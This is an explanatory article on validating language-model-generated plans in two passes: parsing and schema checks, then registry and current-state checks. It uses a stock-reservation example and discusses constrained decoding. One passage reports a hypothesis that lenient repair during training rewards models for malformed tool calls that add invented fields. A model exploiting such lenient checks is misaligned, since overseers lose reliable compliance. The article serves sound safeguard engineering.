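# Checking plans written by language models in two passes: parsing first, then comparison with registries and current state

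## What the validator must decide, and why in two passes

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also write instructions for other software. A shop can give a model a customer's order and a list of permitted operations, and ordinary software then carries out the operations the model chooses. Engineers use the same arrangement to process data, set up cloud servers and direct robots. In these systems, the model writes a *structured plan*, which is text in a machine-readable format. Each step of the plan names an action, its arguments (which item, how many, from where) and the steps that have to come first. The model is called the *generator*.

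A generator may write a plan that breaks off before its last bracket, names an operation that does not exist, or ships goods that the warehouse does not have. Running the plan is a poor way to find such mistakes, because some steps are hard to undo. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a simulator for rehearsing a model's tool calls, gives deleted files, sent emails and placed orders as examples. The usual safeguard is a *validator*, a program that reads the whole plan and accepts or rejects it before any step runs. The validator in *SPIN* (2026), a planning system for industrial tasks, takes the text of the plan and a list of permitted agents, and returns a yes or no with a list of errors. If the answer is no, the error list can go back to the generator for another attempt.

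A validator compares a plan with a schema, a registry and a snapshot. The *schema* is a fixed description of the fields, types and values that a plan may contain. A typical rule is that a quantity must be a whole number. The *registry* is the authoritative list of the actions and objects a plan may refer to, along with each action's argument types. The *snapshot* is a copy of the relevant state of the world at one moment, and its *revision* is a number that identifies that state.

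### An order that cannot ship as planned

Take a small order-handling system. Its registry holds three actions: `reserve_stock` sets units of an item aside at a site, `create_shipment` sends out an order whose units are all set aside, and `issue_refund` returns a customer's money. It also holds two sites, `LEEDS` and `YORK`. Snapshot revision 418 shows 40 free units of item A17 at LEEDS and 30 at YORK. Order 5521 needs 50 units of A17, and the customer has paid. The generator writes this plan:

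```json
{
  "steps": [
    {"id": "s1", "action": "reserve_stock",
     "args": {"item": "A17", "site": "LEEDS", "qty": 30}, "after": []},
    {"id": "s2", "action": "reserve_stock",
     "args": {"item": "A17", "site": "LEEDS", "qty": 20}, "after": ["s1"]},
    {"id": "s3", "action": "create_shipment",
     "args": {"order": 5521}, "after": ["s2"]}
  ]
}
```

The plan is well-formed JSON, a common notation for structured data. Every field has the right type, and every action is in the registry, as is LEEDS. Each reservation looks possible on its own, since 30 and 20 are both less than the 40 units free at LEEDS. But the first step leaves only 10 units free there, and the second needs 20. A *precondition* of a step is a fact that must hold immediately before it, and here the precondition of `s2` fails. The company has 70 units in total and could have filled the order with 30 from LEEDS and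 20 from YORK.

Without a validator, the first step would succeed and the second would fail. Thirty units would then stay reserved for an order that cannot ship, until somebody noticed and released them.

### Four reasons to separate the passes

The order system's validator works in two passes. The *syntactic pass* checks whether the text parses and fits the schema. The *semantic pass* checks whether the plan's names exist in the registry and whether its steps fit the snapshot. The plan for order 5521 gets through the syntactic pass but fails the semantic pass at `s2`.

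The order of the passes is partly necessary, because a program can only check the meaning of an object it has already parsed. If the plan above lost one bracket, it would still contain the letters LEEDS, but nothing would mark them as a site rather than part of an item name or a stray comment. The later checks can also depend on one another. *PlanCompiler* (Harikumar, 2026) describes a system that turns a model's JSON plan into a Python program after seven checks in a fixed order. If the first check finds a building block that is missing from the registry, the validator stops, because the other six checks assume that every block exists.

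The two passes also depend on things that change at different rates. The syntactic pass depends on the schema, so its verdict on a given text holds until an engineer edits the schema. The semantic pass depends on the registry, which changes when someone adds a site or retires an action, and on the stock, which changes with every sale. If a delivery of ten units reached LEEDS, the same plan would become sound. A semantic verdict therefore applies only to one state of the registry and one revision of the snapshot, and a system that stores the verdict without the revision cannot safely reuse it.

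Engineers who manage cloud servers have worked with this split for years. Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for setting up servers and networks from text files, has two commands for checking those files. According to the manual page *terraform validate command*, `validate` tests whether a file is syntactically valid and internally consistent, regardless of the existing state, and is safe to run automatically on every save. To check a file with the actual inputs and target of a particular run, the user runs `plan`, which starts with its own validation.

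Terraform also offers some evidence that the two checks catch different faults. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) had seven models write 510 configurations each. GPT-5.4 passed `validate` most often, in 85.3% of cases, but only 73.1% of those files passed `plan`. CodeLlama 13B, a much smaller model, got just 132 files past `validate`, but 124 of them (93.9%) passed `plan`. A model's pass rate on the first check is therefore a poor guide to its pass rate on the second. These figures don't show that the smaller model plans better, because it may have passed `validate` mainly on the easier requests. The match with the order system is also loose, because `validate` checks attribute names and value types as well as syntax.

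A third reason is that the two kinds of fault need different remedies. When a bracket is missing, the generator can rewrite the same plan in the proper form, or the operator can turn on constrained decoding, which stops the model from producing text that breaks the format. Neither helps with the shortage at LEEDS, which requires the generator to choose different steps. If YORK were empty too, no rewriting would help and the order would have to wait.

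*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) found that forcing a model's output to fit a schema did little to make its content correct. Li gave four open models 300 restaurant orders, once with the schema pasted into the prompt and once with a provider setting that forces the output to fit it. For Llama-3.1-8B, forcing raised the share of outputs that fit the schema from 68.7% to 100%, but the share of orders that were right in every detail rose only from 31.7% to 36.0%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The strongest model, GPT-OSS 120B, fit the schema every time under both settings and got 83.0% of orders right without forcing and 81.3% with it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that where Llama and Mistral models already produced well-formed tool calls, adding a schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points.

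The two kinds of fault are partly related, though. In Li's experiment, the forced setting also cut the share of orders that Llama wrongly accepted from 13.3% to 8.3%, a statistically significant drop. Li's menu had only seven items and the requests came from templates, so the percentages are a poor guide to error rates in a real restaurant. The gap between form and content would probably appear there too.

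Parsing first also saves work. Parsing a short text takes almost no time and touches nothing outside the program, while the semantic pass has to read the registry and query a stock database that other software is using. If the text is broken, the validator can skip the semantic pass. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) bases a whole design for software agents on this ordering. It calls a check written as ordinary program logic a *gate* and a check that needs a call to a language model a *judge*, and the judge sees only what the gate has cleared. In the paper's pilot study, gates produced eight of the nine corrections at no additional cost, though the pilot was small (47 runs on question-answering tasks). Both passes of the order validator are gates in this sense, so it saves less, and in a system of its size the saving alone would hardly justify the split.

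### Compilers, and where authors draw the line

Compilers divided the work this way long before language models existed. A compiler, the program that translates source code into something a machine can run, first parses the text into a tree. *A Map of the Territory*, a chapter of the programming-language textbook *Crafting Interpreters*, gives the example `a + b`. The parsed tree records an addition of `a` and `b`, but not what either name refers to. The compiler must then find each name's definition before it can check whether the types of `a` and `b` allow addition. It looks the names up in the symbol table, which it uses throughout the semantic stage, as *Introduction to Compilers and Language Design* explains.

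The registry does the job of a compiler's symbol table. A programmer adds entries to the symbol table by defining things in the program, but the registry lies outside the plan and somebody else maintains it. This difference matters for safety because it prevents the generator from defining a new action by mentioning it.

Some compilers check names as they parse, in a single pass. This restricts the language. In C, for example, a function has to be declared above the code that calls it. A plan validator could also use a single pass if every step referred only to earlier steps, and some plan formats require this. *SPA* (2026), a security design for agents that keep data from one query to the next, lets a plan use a variable only after the step that defines it. But compilers have no counterpart to the snapshot, because whether a program compiles does not depend on current state, such as how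 many units are in Leeds this morning. Terraform's `plan` is a closer comparison for checks against the snapshot.

Authors disagree about which checks are syntactic. In the order system's validator, the syntactic pass covers parsing and the schema, and the semantic pass checks names. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) makes schema checking a separate layer between a format check and a live deployment. *Gecko* classes the existence of a tool, the presence of its required arguments and their basic types as syntactic, and uses "semantic" for errors such as writing "Apple Inc." where the tool's description calls for a stock ticker. *AgenticData* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), a system that answers questions about a company's data, also treats a non-existent column or a wrong tool name as a "grammar" error. Its semantic check tests whether the plan answers the user's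 question.

In the last two systems, the semantic check relies on a language model, and whatever fixed rules can decide counts as syntax or grammar. The order system uses only fixed rules in both passes; one pass covers what stays constant and the other covers what changes. So a reader comparing error rates from different papers first has to check what each paper counts as "semantic".

*SPA* also differs in timing. Its validator checks the plan's structure and variables before the plan runs, but checks a tool's arguments against the tool's schema only when the plan calls the tool. There is a case for this when an earlier step has yet to compute the argument, since there is no value to check. However, an accepted plan can still stop partway through because an argument doesn't match the schema.

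### Validator, filter and monitor

A validator returns a verdict on a plan without changing it. Samani and Atkeson (2026) distinguish validators from filters and runtime monitors in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, a review about robots and other systems that rely on language models. A *filter* changes an action just before it runs so that it breaks no rule. A *runtime monitor* hands control to a fallback during execution when the system comes close to a violation.

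The three would handle order 5521 differently. The validator rejects the plan, and no stock moves. A filter might cut the second reservation from 20 units to the 10 that LEEDS has left, so the reservation would go through but the order would be ten units short. A small correction like this often works for a robot arm, since a slightly slower movement still reaches the cup, but changing the quantity in an order changes what the customer gets. Li advises against automatically repairing safety-related fields, such as allergies, and recommends that the system ask the customer instead.

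The monitor catches changes that happen after validation, which no validator can do. Suppose the generator corrects its plan to reserve 30 units at LEEDS and 20 at YORK. The validator accepts the new plan against revision 418, and a moment later another order takes 25 units from LEEDS, leaving only 15. The verdict was correct for the snapshot, but only the monitor, which watches execution, can now stop the plan.

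Working systems sometimes mix these roles. In Harikumar's test set-up, for instance, a filter replaces a malformed list of connections between steps with a simple chain before the validator receives the plan. The acceptance rate therefore describes the repaired plans, which may be better than what the model wrote.

### What acceptance does not mean

Even with a bug-free validator, acceptance means only that a plan fits the schema, uses names in the registry, and consists of steps the snapshot allows. Afoud and Wu make the general point that a gate lets through any error its rule does not cover.

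A valid plan can still be inefficient. The generator could fill order 5521 with ten reservations of five units each, spread over the two sites, and the validator would accept the plan. *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark for planning under constraints, handles this by sorting plans into invalid, suboptimal and optimal. It can do so because its software has already computed the lowest possible plan cost for each puzzle, a figure that an order desk seldom has.

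A more serious problem is that a valid plan may have nothing to do with what the user wanted. For example, a plan might contain the single step `issue_refund` for order 5521. It parses, the action is in the registry, and the customer has paid, so a refund is possible. Both passes accept the plan, and a customer who was waiting for 50 units gets a refund instead. Li's restaurant data contain a similar real case. A customer asked for two vegan bowls, only one of them with avocado, and the model ordered both with avocado, which the menu allows.

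Such errors can make up most of a model's remaining failures once it does the rest well. With the forced schema, Li's strongest model accepted no order that it should have refused because of availability, allergy or diet, but it still got 18.7% of cases wrong. A check against the menu and the safety rules would have caught few of those, if any. Some were minor, because Li's scoring counted even a missing default size as a failure. Harikumar found something similar with data-processing tasks, where the validator caught 9 of 22 failures in 300 tasks. The other 13 plans passed all seven checks and ran without error, but their output lacked a required column. In those cases the model had written its own database query in a free-text field, and the validator checked only that the field was present.

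*IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025), a paper on cloud infrastructure, uses the term *intent errors* for this problem, in which the generated set-up may be technically valid but still fails a check against what the user asked for. Sending technical errors back to the model does not necessarily fix intent errors. *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026) describes an earlier system, IaCGen, that improved its rate of successful deployments this way, while adherence to the user's intent stayed far below that rate.

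A validator can narrow the gap if it has a statement of the goal. The plan checker in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) tests that every line parses as an action, that every precondition holds, and that the goal is true after the last action. The refund plan would fail the last test if the goal were "order 5521 shipped in full". The puzzles in that study come with goals already written in a formal language, but a customer's request is an ordinary sentence that someone must translate before a program can test it. If the language model that wrote the plan also translates the request, one misreading can make both the plan and the test wrong.

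## Turning the model's text into a typed plan

The syntactic pass takes a string and either rejects it or returns a *typed object*, a data structure in which `qty` is a number that a program can subtract. The validator finds the plan in the model's reply, removes any surrounding text, parses the plan, and checks its fields and values. At each step, the engineer chooses between silent repair and rejection. Repair avoids another call to the model, but most repairs rely on a guess about the intended plan, and other software then acts on that guess.

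### Finding the plan in the reply

Before parsing the text, the validator should check whether the model finished writing it. A provider's API returns a status with every reply. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a page of developer documentation, lists two statuses under which the text may not fit the schema even when the API enforces one. One means that the model refused the request, and the other that the reply reached its limit on *tokens*, the word fragments in which models write. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* also describes replies that a content filter interrupts. A reply cut off at the token limit needs a higher limit, but asking the model to correct its syntax won't help after a refusal. Anthropic returns refusals with the ordinary success code 200, so a program that checks only that code will try to parse the refusal as a plan.

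Now suppose the generator writes the same plan for order 5521 but opens with "Here is the plan:" and puts the JSON in a Markdown fence, a pair of three-backtick lines whose contents chat windows display as a code box. A strict parser fails at the "H" in "Here". In *Self-Correcting Structured Output in Spring AI 2.0*, Tzolov (2026) reports that the standard converter in Spring AI, a Java framework, fails in the same way. Tzolov gives a short replacement that extracts the contents of a fenced block and passes them to the same strict parser.

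Stripping a fence is about the safest repair, because it changes nothing inside the plan. But if a reply contains two fenced blocks, such as a draft and a correction, Tzolov's code takes the first, which may be the wrong one. The discarded sentence may also matter, for instance if it indicated that the quantity was uncertain. It is safer for a validator to strip the fence only when there is exactly one block, and to log the discarded text.

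Once the code fence is stripped, the plan for order 5521 parses and fits the schema. The semantic pass then rejects it because of the stock shortage at LEEDS. Without stripping, the generator would have used one retry to remove the backticks before receiving the stock error.

### Parsing: duplicate keys and cut-off lists

Parsing looks like the one step with no choices in it, but JSON parsers differ on some inputs. Take these arguments:

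```json
{"item": "A17", "site": "LEEDS", "qty": 30, "qty": 20}
```

The JSON standard advises against repeating a key but does not specify how a parser must handle it. Python's standard parser keeps the last value, while others keep the first or reject the text. If a plan gives two quantities under the same key, and the validator and the stock reservation software use different parsers, the validator can approve 20 units while the software reserves 30. The validator should reject the plan rather than try to repair it, because nothing in the text shows which quantity is correct. In Python, this check takes a few extra lines of code.

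Cut-off text is more dangerous when software repairs it. An ordinary parser rejects a plan that stops halfway, but some libraries close the open brackets so that it parses. If the reply for order 5521 broke off just after step `s2`, the repaired plan would contain two reservations and no shipment, and every field in it would be valid. If the schema had made `after` optional, a break in the middle of `30` could even have produced a reservation of 3 units. Checking the API's status catches most of these cases. As a second check, the plan format can require the number of steps in a field before the list, so that a shortened list doesn't match the count.

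### Types and bounds

The part of the order system's schema that covers a reservation's arguments might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "item": {"type": "string"},
    "site": {"type": "string"},
    "qty":  {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1}
  },
  "required": ["item", "site", "qty"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

In a second variant of the plan, the generator writes `"qty": "thirty"` in step `s1`. An older edition of Anthropic's *Structured outputs* gives a similar example, in which a booking system needs the number of passengers as an integer but may receive `"two"` or `"2"` when nothing enforces the type.

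Pydantic, a widely used Python library for checking data against a schema, converts the string "30" to the number 30 unless the developer turns on strict mode, but it reports an error for "thirty". An engineer could add a table of number words to handle "thirty", but that would still leave "three dozen", "30 pallets" and "1.500", which means one and a half in London and fifteen hundred in Berlin. A reasonable rule is to convert only text that has a single possible reading and reject everything else. Rejecting "thirty" requires one more call to the model, which is a smaller problem than loading a van with the wrong number of boxes.

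A repair can also be safe when the missing value is recorded elsewhere. *DUPLEX* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot planner whose first checking layer fills in an object's missing type from the formal file that already defines the types. The script copies a known fact, so it doesn't have to interpret the model's text.

The line `"minimum": 1` rejects negative quantities, which would otherwise pass as whole numbers. If the warehouse software subtracted a reservation of −20 units without checking the sign, the free stock at LEEDS would rise by 20.

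### Fields that the schema does not know

The last line of the schema, `"additionalProperties": false`, makes the validator reject any field that the schema does not name. Pydantic drops unknown fields by default. This is harmless when the field does not affect what the plan does, such as `"note": "urgent"`. But if the generator adds `"only_if_paid": true` to a shipment, a validator that ignores the field will approve the shipment without the payment condition.

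Models invent fields often enough to cause practical problems, and better models do not necessarily do so less often. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, traced a fault in the coding agent Pi, whose editing tool takes a list of replacements, each with an `oldText` and a `newText`. Unlike older Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added a third field to a replacement, such as `requireUnique`, `in_file` or `oldText2`. In the rejected calls that Ronacher inspected, the two real fields were correct to the byte. A fresh one-line request never triggered the fault, but when he continued one user's long session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved that rate, and turning on Anthropic's strict mode for tool calls eliminated the fault in his runs.

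Ronacher hypothesizes that silent repair of malformed calls during training causes the fault. As far as he could tell from its compressed code, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, filters out unknown fields, accepts several names for the same argument and converts types. If Anthropic trains its models inside a program like that, a slightly malformed call still completes the task and earns a reward, so the model has little pressure to follow a schema exactly. Outsiders cannot check this, because neither the training nor the program's source is public. The OpenAI Codex models he tried did not show the fault, though he had no access to GPT-5.6.

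For the order system, his account is a reason to count even harmless repairs. A validator that drops stray fields without recording them will report a perfect pass rate while the generator's output drifts. The team finds out when it switches to a stricter tool, or when a dropped field turns out to have mattered.

### From checked text to an object

Once every field passes, the validator builds the typed object, and all later software should use only that object. If the execution software rereads the model's original text, it parses the plan again under its own rules and loses any repairs the validator made.

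Some systems go further and never let the model write the final format. In *DUPLEX*, the model fills in a JSON form with the objects, relations and states that it finds in a description. A fixed script then writes the planning problem in PDDL, a formal language for such problems, and a conventional planner solves it. Hua and colleagues claim 100% syntactic correctness for the PDDL, which follows from having a fixed script write it. The remaining errors are in the content of the form, such as when the model omits that an oven door is closed. The order system could similarly ask only for a list of sites and quantities and let a script write the three steps, but it would then be unable to handle orders that need a different sequence.

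### When one fault hides another

Because the steps run in order, a fault at an early step can hide a later one. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) measured how often this happens. Nine OpenAI and Anthropic models answered questions from two public collections, one on general knowledge and one on company finances. Every question went through three stages: naming the relevant entities, gathering facts about them, and writing an answer. Each stage had its own schema, which Verma pasted into the prompt with an instruction to return only JSON, without code fences. Pydantic checked each reply, and a failed reply went back to the model with the error message, up to three more times.

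The main results cover 3,997 attempts across 18 configurations, each a combination of model, schema version and question collection. Of these attempts, 1,126 (28.2%) failed. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, produced 878 of the failures, and without it the failure rate falls to 9.3%. Retrying worked well overall, as 948 of 973 runs completed all three stages.

Verma's classifier labelled only one failure as broken JSON in the ordinary sense, an empty reply that had used up its whole token allowance. Markdown fences accounted for 681 failures (60.5%), over-long text or lists for 263 and identifiers that broke a naming pattern for 126. Another 38 replies returned the schema itself instead of data that fits it. A model's failure rate alone is not enough for an engineer to know what to fix. GPT-4o mini (13.6%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (15.7%) and GPT-4o (16.0%) failed at similar rates, but GPT-4o mini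 most often broke naming patterns, Claude Sonnet 4.6 most often exceeded length limits and GPT-4o most often copied the schema.

Verma then removed the fence from each of the 681 fenced replies and checked them again. Only 327 (48.0%) were valid. Of the 354 invalid replies, 327 broke a length limit, 26 broke a naming pattern and one lacked a required field. The overall rate mostly reflects Haiku's replies, which made up 640 of the 681 and were valid 45.3% of the time. Sonnet 5 produced the other 41, of which 37 were valid.

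The retry loop did not detect these hidden faults because it parsed the raw reply and stopped at the first backtick. Of 1,101 retry messages, 354 (32.2%) reported only a parse error when the reply also had a schema violation. Haiku fenced all 475 of its first attempts. After it received the parse error, 240 of its second attempts were valid and 165 still had a fence. From the third attempt on, every failure was about length. In all 24 cases where Haiku ran out of retries, the same field had been over its limit since the first attempt, and in 23 of them the model received only one message about the limit before its last attempt. Verma proposes stripping the fence first and building the message from whatever fault remains, but did not test whether models would then do better.

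The order system can have the same problem. Suppose the plan is fenced and has "thirty" in step `s1`, in addition to the shortage at LEEDS. If the validator reports these three faults one at a time, the generator needs three retries to fix them, which is all that Verma's set-up allowed. Stripping the fence before parsing saves one retry.

Hidden faults can also mislead people who tune prompts. When Verma added examples of right and wrong formatting to Haiku's prompt, fenced replies fell from 49.0% to 25.0% of attempts, while length failures seemed to rise from 14.4% to 22.7%. Counting the ones under fences, the total went from 37.8% to 36.9%, so the new prompt had mostly uncovered faults that were there before. (The two groups of questions did not match, so the comparison can't show which prompt is better.)

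Some of the failures came from the schema more than from the models. Sonnet 4.6 broke a 250-character limit with notes of 251 to 315 characters. Rechecking its 178 stored replies against higher limits cut the failures from 28 to 10. Verma suggests measuring how long a field usually is before setting its limit. Length limits also belong in a separate rule, because if a naming pattern includes the maximum length, an over-long name shows up as a pattern fault. An engineer may then respond by allowing more kinds of characters, which doesn't fix the length problem.

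Verma's study used only schemas that Verma wrote, covered two vendors, and checked only whether replies had the right form. The percentages would differ for another schema, as the experiment with higher limits shows. But any validator that works in order will also stop at the first fault and report only that one.

### Constrained decoding

A provider can also prevent many of these faults while the model is writing. To produce each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. *Constrained decoding* first removes every token that would break a given grammar, then picks from the rest. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) explains that Outlines, an open-source library for this, turns a JSON schema into a finite-state machine, a table that records how far the text has got and which tokens may come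 next. Other libraries add a stack to track nested brackets.

The order system's schema requires the reply to start with an opening brace, so the model cannot begin with a greeting or a code fence. Only a number can follow `"qty":`, so the model cannot write the string "thirty" there. It also cannot add fields that the schema does not name, which is consistent with Ronacher's observation that strict mode ended the invented fields.

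OpenAI's first product in this area, JSON mode, produced valid JSON but did not make it follow a schema. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* announced a feature that did. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes the same technique for the arguments of tool calls. Teams that run open models themselves can also use this technique. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) reports that the serving engines vLLM and TensorRT-LLM both use a library called XGrammar, and that SGLang supports JSON constraints.

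Each of these products supports only part of JSON Schema, and the supported parts differ. The table is based on the two companies' documentation from August to October 2026.

| Schema feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Types and required fields | yes | yes |
| Fixed list of values | yes, up to 1,000 values per schema | yes, but capital letters may differ |
| Smallest and largest number | yes | no |
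| Text patterns | yes | simple ones |
| Text length | not among the listed features | no |
| Length of a list | minimum and maximum | only a minimum of 0 or 1 |
| Optional fields | no, but a field may hold null | up to 24 per request |
| Structures that contain themselves | yes | no |
| Unknown fields | schema must forbid them | schema must forbid them |

The order system's `"minimum": 1` therefore works with OpenAI's models, except fine-tuned ones, but Anthropic's API returns an error. According to dottxt, a company that sells its own structured-output service, Anthropic's client library removes such rules from the schema, adds them to the field descriptions as plain text, and then checks the reply. dottxt also says it found in February 2026 that Google's Gemini silently ignored rules it did not support. If so, Gemini's behaviour is the worst for someone writing a validator, because a schema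 that forbids negative quantities would appear to be enforced when it isn't.

Open-source libraries also vary in which schema features they support. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), by Geng and colleagues, compared six constrained-decoding frameworks on about ten thousand schemas from real software, and Verma summarises the result as substantial variation in feature support.

Anthropic also limits how complex schemas can be. It compiles each schema into a grammar, which delays the first request, and caches the grammar for 24 hours after its last use. It stops compiling any schema that takes more than 180 seconds and allows at most 20 strict tools per request. Ronacher presumes that limits like these are why Anthropic does not use strict mode in Claude Code.

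Enforcement would presumably have removed the fences Verma found in Haiku 4.5's output, since the model is on Anthropic's list of those that support structured outputs. The length violations that the fences hid would have remained, because Anthropic's grammar does not cover text length, but they would at least have shown up on the first attempt.

### What a grammar cannot enforce

Many rules in a plan connect one field to another. In the order plan, `after` may name only steps that exist, and the reservations should add up to the 50 units of order 5521. Verma says that such cross-field checks have no counterpart in JSON Schema. Caldeira (2026) appears to disagree in *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12*, which gives a banking example where the schema requires an approval code for transfers above 10,000 dollars. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, a standard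 for connecting models to tools, lets tool authors publish conditional rules of this kind.

Both are largely right. JSON Schema can require one field when another passes a fixed threshold, but it can't add up a list or compare two values the model has chosen. The decoder may also not support every rule that JSON Schema can express. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, for example, lists if-then rules among its supported features. Caldeira's demonstration therefore checks the arguments after the model has written them.

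Cross-field rules need not cause many failures. Verma's schemas had four, including one that required a count to match the length of a list, and none of the 2,875 attempts that reached those checks broke any of them. However, those attempts had already passed every other check, so they were the better ones.

Facts that change are also a poor fit for a grammar. The schema can include a short, stable list of site names, but a limit based on the stock at LEEDS would require compiling a new grammar after every sale. The limit would also have missed the fault in order 5521, because each reservation is within the limit by itself.

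Tzolov therefore recommends combining provider enforcement with validation and retries where a wrong field would do damage. The combination is also useful in Spring AI because, if a model does not support enforcement, the framework ignores the setting without an error and asks for the format in the prompt instead.

### Does it make the answers worse?

Engineers have worried for some time that a forced format damages the content. Suppose the generator is about to write "thirty" after `"qty":`, so it gives 90% probability to a quotation mark, 7% to the digit 3 and 3% to the digit 5. Constrained decoding removes the quotation mark and scales up the rest, so the digit 3 gets 70% and the digit 5 gets 30%. In three cases out of ten, the plan may now contain 50 units, the size of the whole order, instead of thirty. Without the constraint, the parser would have rejected "thirty" and exposed the problem,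 but it accepts 50 as a valid number.

Published research also describes this effect. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* cites work in which masking steered models towards text that was valid at each step but wrong as a whole, and another study in which models with 7 to 9 billion parameters became less accurate at mathematics. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that the smallest models are affected most. They often need to write out intermediate steps, and a rigid schema leaves no room for those steps. For a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters, keeping to the format can take up a noticeable share of its ability.

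*Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues the opposite, offering a proof that the technique does no harm as long as the prompt and the expected format stay the same. The condition matters because an experiment that compares free prose with enforced JSON changes both the requested format and the decoding, so any loss may come from asking for JSON. An order desk needs JSON either way, so the relevant comparison is between JSON that is only requested and JSON that is enforced. Li's experiment with restaurant orders made that comparison and found little difference in how many orders were right.

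Enforcing the format helps on tasks that are mostly about getting the format right. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) used 100 instructions, each with a schema and a correct answer. Every model tested did best with a grammar built from the schema, second best with a general JSON grammar, and worst with no grammar. Ronacher had been wary of constrained decoding because it might affect quality, but he wrote that the invented fields had changed his mind considerably.

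For the order system, the evidence favours turning enforcement on, with more caution for a very small model. Some of the remaining risk depends on whether the model can reason before it writes the plan. Anthropic applies the grammar only to the final reply, so a model with a separate reasoning phase can still reason freely beforehand. For a model without one, a common remedy is to add an explanation field, which helps only if it comes before the steps. OpenAI writes fields in the order of the schema, but Anthropic writes all required fields first, so an optional explanation would come after the plan. The explanation should also be short, because Anthropic warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may cause the model to refuse.

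## Checking names and references against a registry

A plan that parses and fits the schema can still name things that do not exist. Suppose the generator writes this for order 5521:

```json
{
  "steps": [
    {"id": "s1", "action": "allocate_stock",
     "args": {"item": "A17", "site": "LEEDS", "qty": 30}, "after": []},
    {"id": "s2", "action": "reserve_stock",
     "args": {"item": "A17", "site": "LEEDS2", "qty": 20}, "after": ["s1"]},
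    {"id": "s3", "action": "create_shipment",
     "args": {"order": 5521}, "after": ["s2"]}
  ]
}
```

Both invented names are plausible, because many warehouse programs have an operation called "allocate" and a company with one site in Leeds might open another. The validator has to look up both names to find that this company has neither.

### What a registry entry holds

The order system's entry for `reserve_stock` might look like this:

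```json
{
  "name": "reserve_stock",
  "version": 3,
  "args": {"item": "item", "site": "site", "qty": "positive integer"},
  "requires": "free(item, site) >= qty",
  "effect": "free(item, site) falls by qty",
  "returns": "reservation",
  "allowed_for": ["order_desk", "warehouse_staff"]
}
```

The registry's argument types are narrower than the schema's. The schema accepts any string as a site, but the registry accepts only the name of an object whose type is `site`. An action's version matters when its meaning changes but its name doesn't. If version 2 counted boxes of ten and version 3 counts single units, a plan written for version 2 would reserve a tenth of the intended stock under version 3, even though every name in it would still be valid.

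Much of this can be written compactly in PDDL, the planning language that DUPLEX also uses. In the definitions given in *NL2Plan* (Gestrin, Kuhlmann and Seipp, 2024), an object has a name and a type, and an action has a name, a precondition and an effect. The paper's example loads package `p1` into truck `t1` at location `l1`. The precondition is that `at(p1, l1)` and `at(t1, l1)` are both true, and the effect is that `loaded(p1, t1)` becomes true and `at(p1, l1)` becomes false. Types form a tree, so an action that requires a vehicle also accepts a truck.

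Each registry entry in Harikumar's PlanCompiler has seven fields: a name, a description, an input type, an output type, the required parameters, the file that holds the code, and the name of the function to call. The function name has its own field so the compiler never has to infer it from the name in the plan.

An entry can also cause mistakes by supplying a default for a parameter that the plan should specify. PlanCompiler's sorting step once had a default direction. When a task asked for descending order and the model left the direction out, the program sorted in ascending order and reported no error. Harikumar made the direction a required parameter, and the validator now rejects plans that omit it. The order system would have the same problem if `site` defaulted to LEEDS.

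### Six checks, in order

| Check | A plan for order 5521 that fails it |
|---|---|
| The action exists | `s1` calls `allocate_stock` |
| The arguments match the action's signature | `create_shipment` has a site but no order number |
| The named objects exist | `s2` names the site LEEDS2 |
| Each step refers only to earlier steps | `s1` has `s2` in its `after` list |
| The dependencies contain no cycle | `s1` waits for `s2`, which waits for `s1` |
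| Output types fit the inputs they feed | a step that needs a reservation receives a refund receipt |

Since `allocate_stock` has no registry entry, the validator can't check the arguments of `s1`. It can still check `s2`, whose action exists, and report LEEDS2 in the same pass, which saves a retry.

A validator can safely correct spelling conventions as long as only one registry entry matches. PlanCompiler does this before validation, converting a name such as `csv_parser` to the registry's `CSVParser`. Correcting LEEDS2 to LEEDS is riskier because the name could be a slip for LEEDS, a guess at a second warehouse, or a confused attempt to draw on more stock than LEEDS has. The change would also bring back the original shortage. If LEEDS had held 60 units, the corrected plan would have passed even though the correction was a guess.

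The two dependency checks overlap. A cycle needs at least one step that depends on a later one, so a plan whose format allows only references to earlier steps cannot contain a cycle. If steps may appear in any order, the validator needs a separate test, usually Kahn's algorithm. It removes every step that has no dependencies, deletes those steps from the other steps' dependency lists, and repeats until it can remove no more. If any steps remain, the plan contains a cycle.

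Neither check finds a missing dependency. If `s3` had an empty `after` list, every reference in the plan would be correct, but software that runs independent steps in parallel could try to ship the order before reserving the stock.

The last check does not apply to the order system, because `after` sets only the sequence of steps and no step receives another step's output. It would apply if `create_shipment` took the reservations as arguments.

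### A list of names, with repair

*SPIN* has about the simplest registry possible, a list of permitted agent names. Its plans are tagged text. Each step has four lines: the task, the agent that carries it out, the steps it depends on, and the expected output. The validator extracts the tags with text patterns and then checks that

- all four kinds of tag are present, in equal numbers;
- each kind is numbered from 1 upwards without gaps;
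- each dependency is either `None` or a list of step labels such as `#S1 #S2`;
- each dependency points to an earlier step;
- each agent is on the list.

The validator continues after a fault where it can, so one report can cover several mistakes. One mistake can also produce several messages. In a test plan with two steps, a dependency on step 3 produced two errors, one for a number out of range and one for a forward reference. The planner receives the errors, its old plan and an instruction to change as little as possible.

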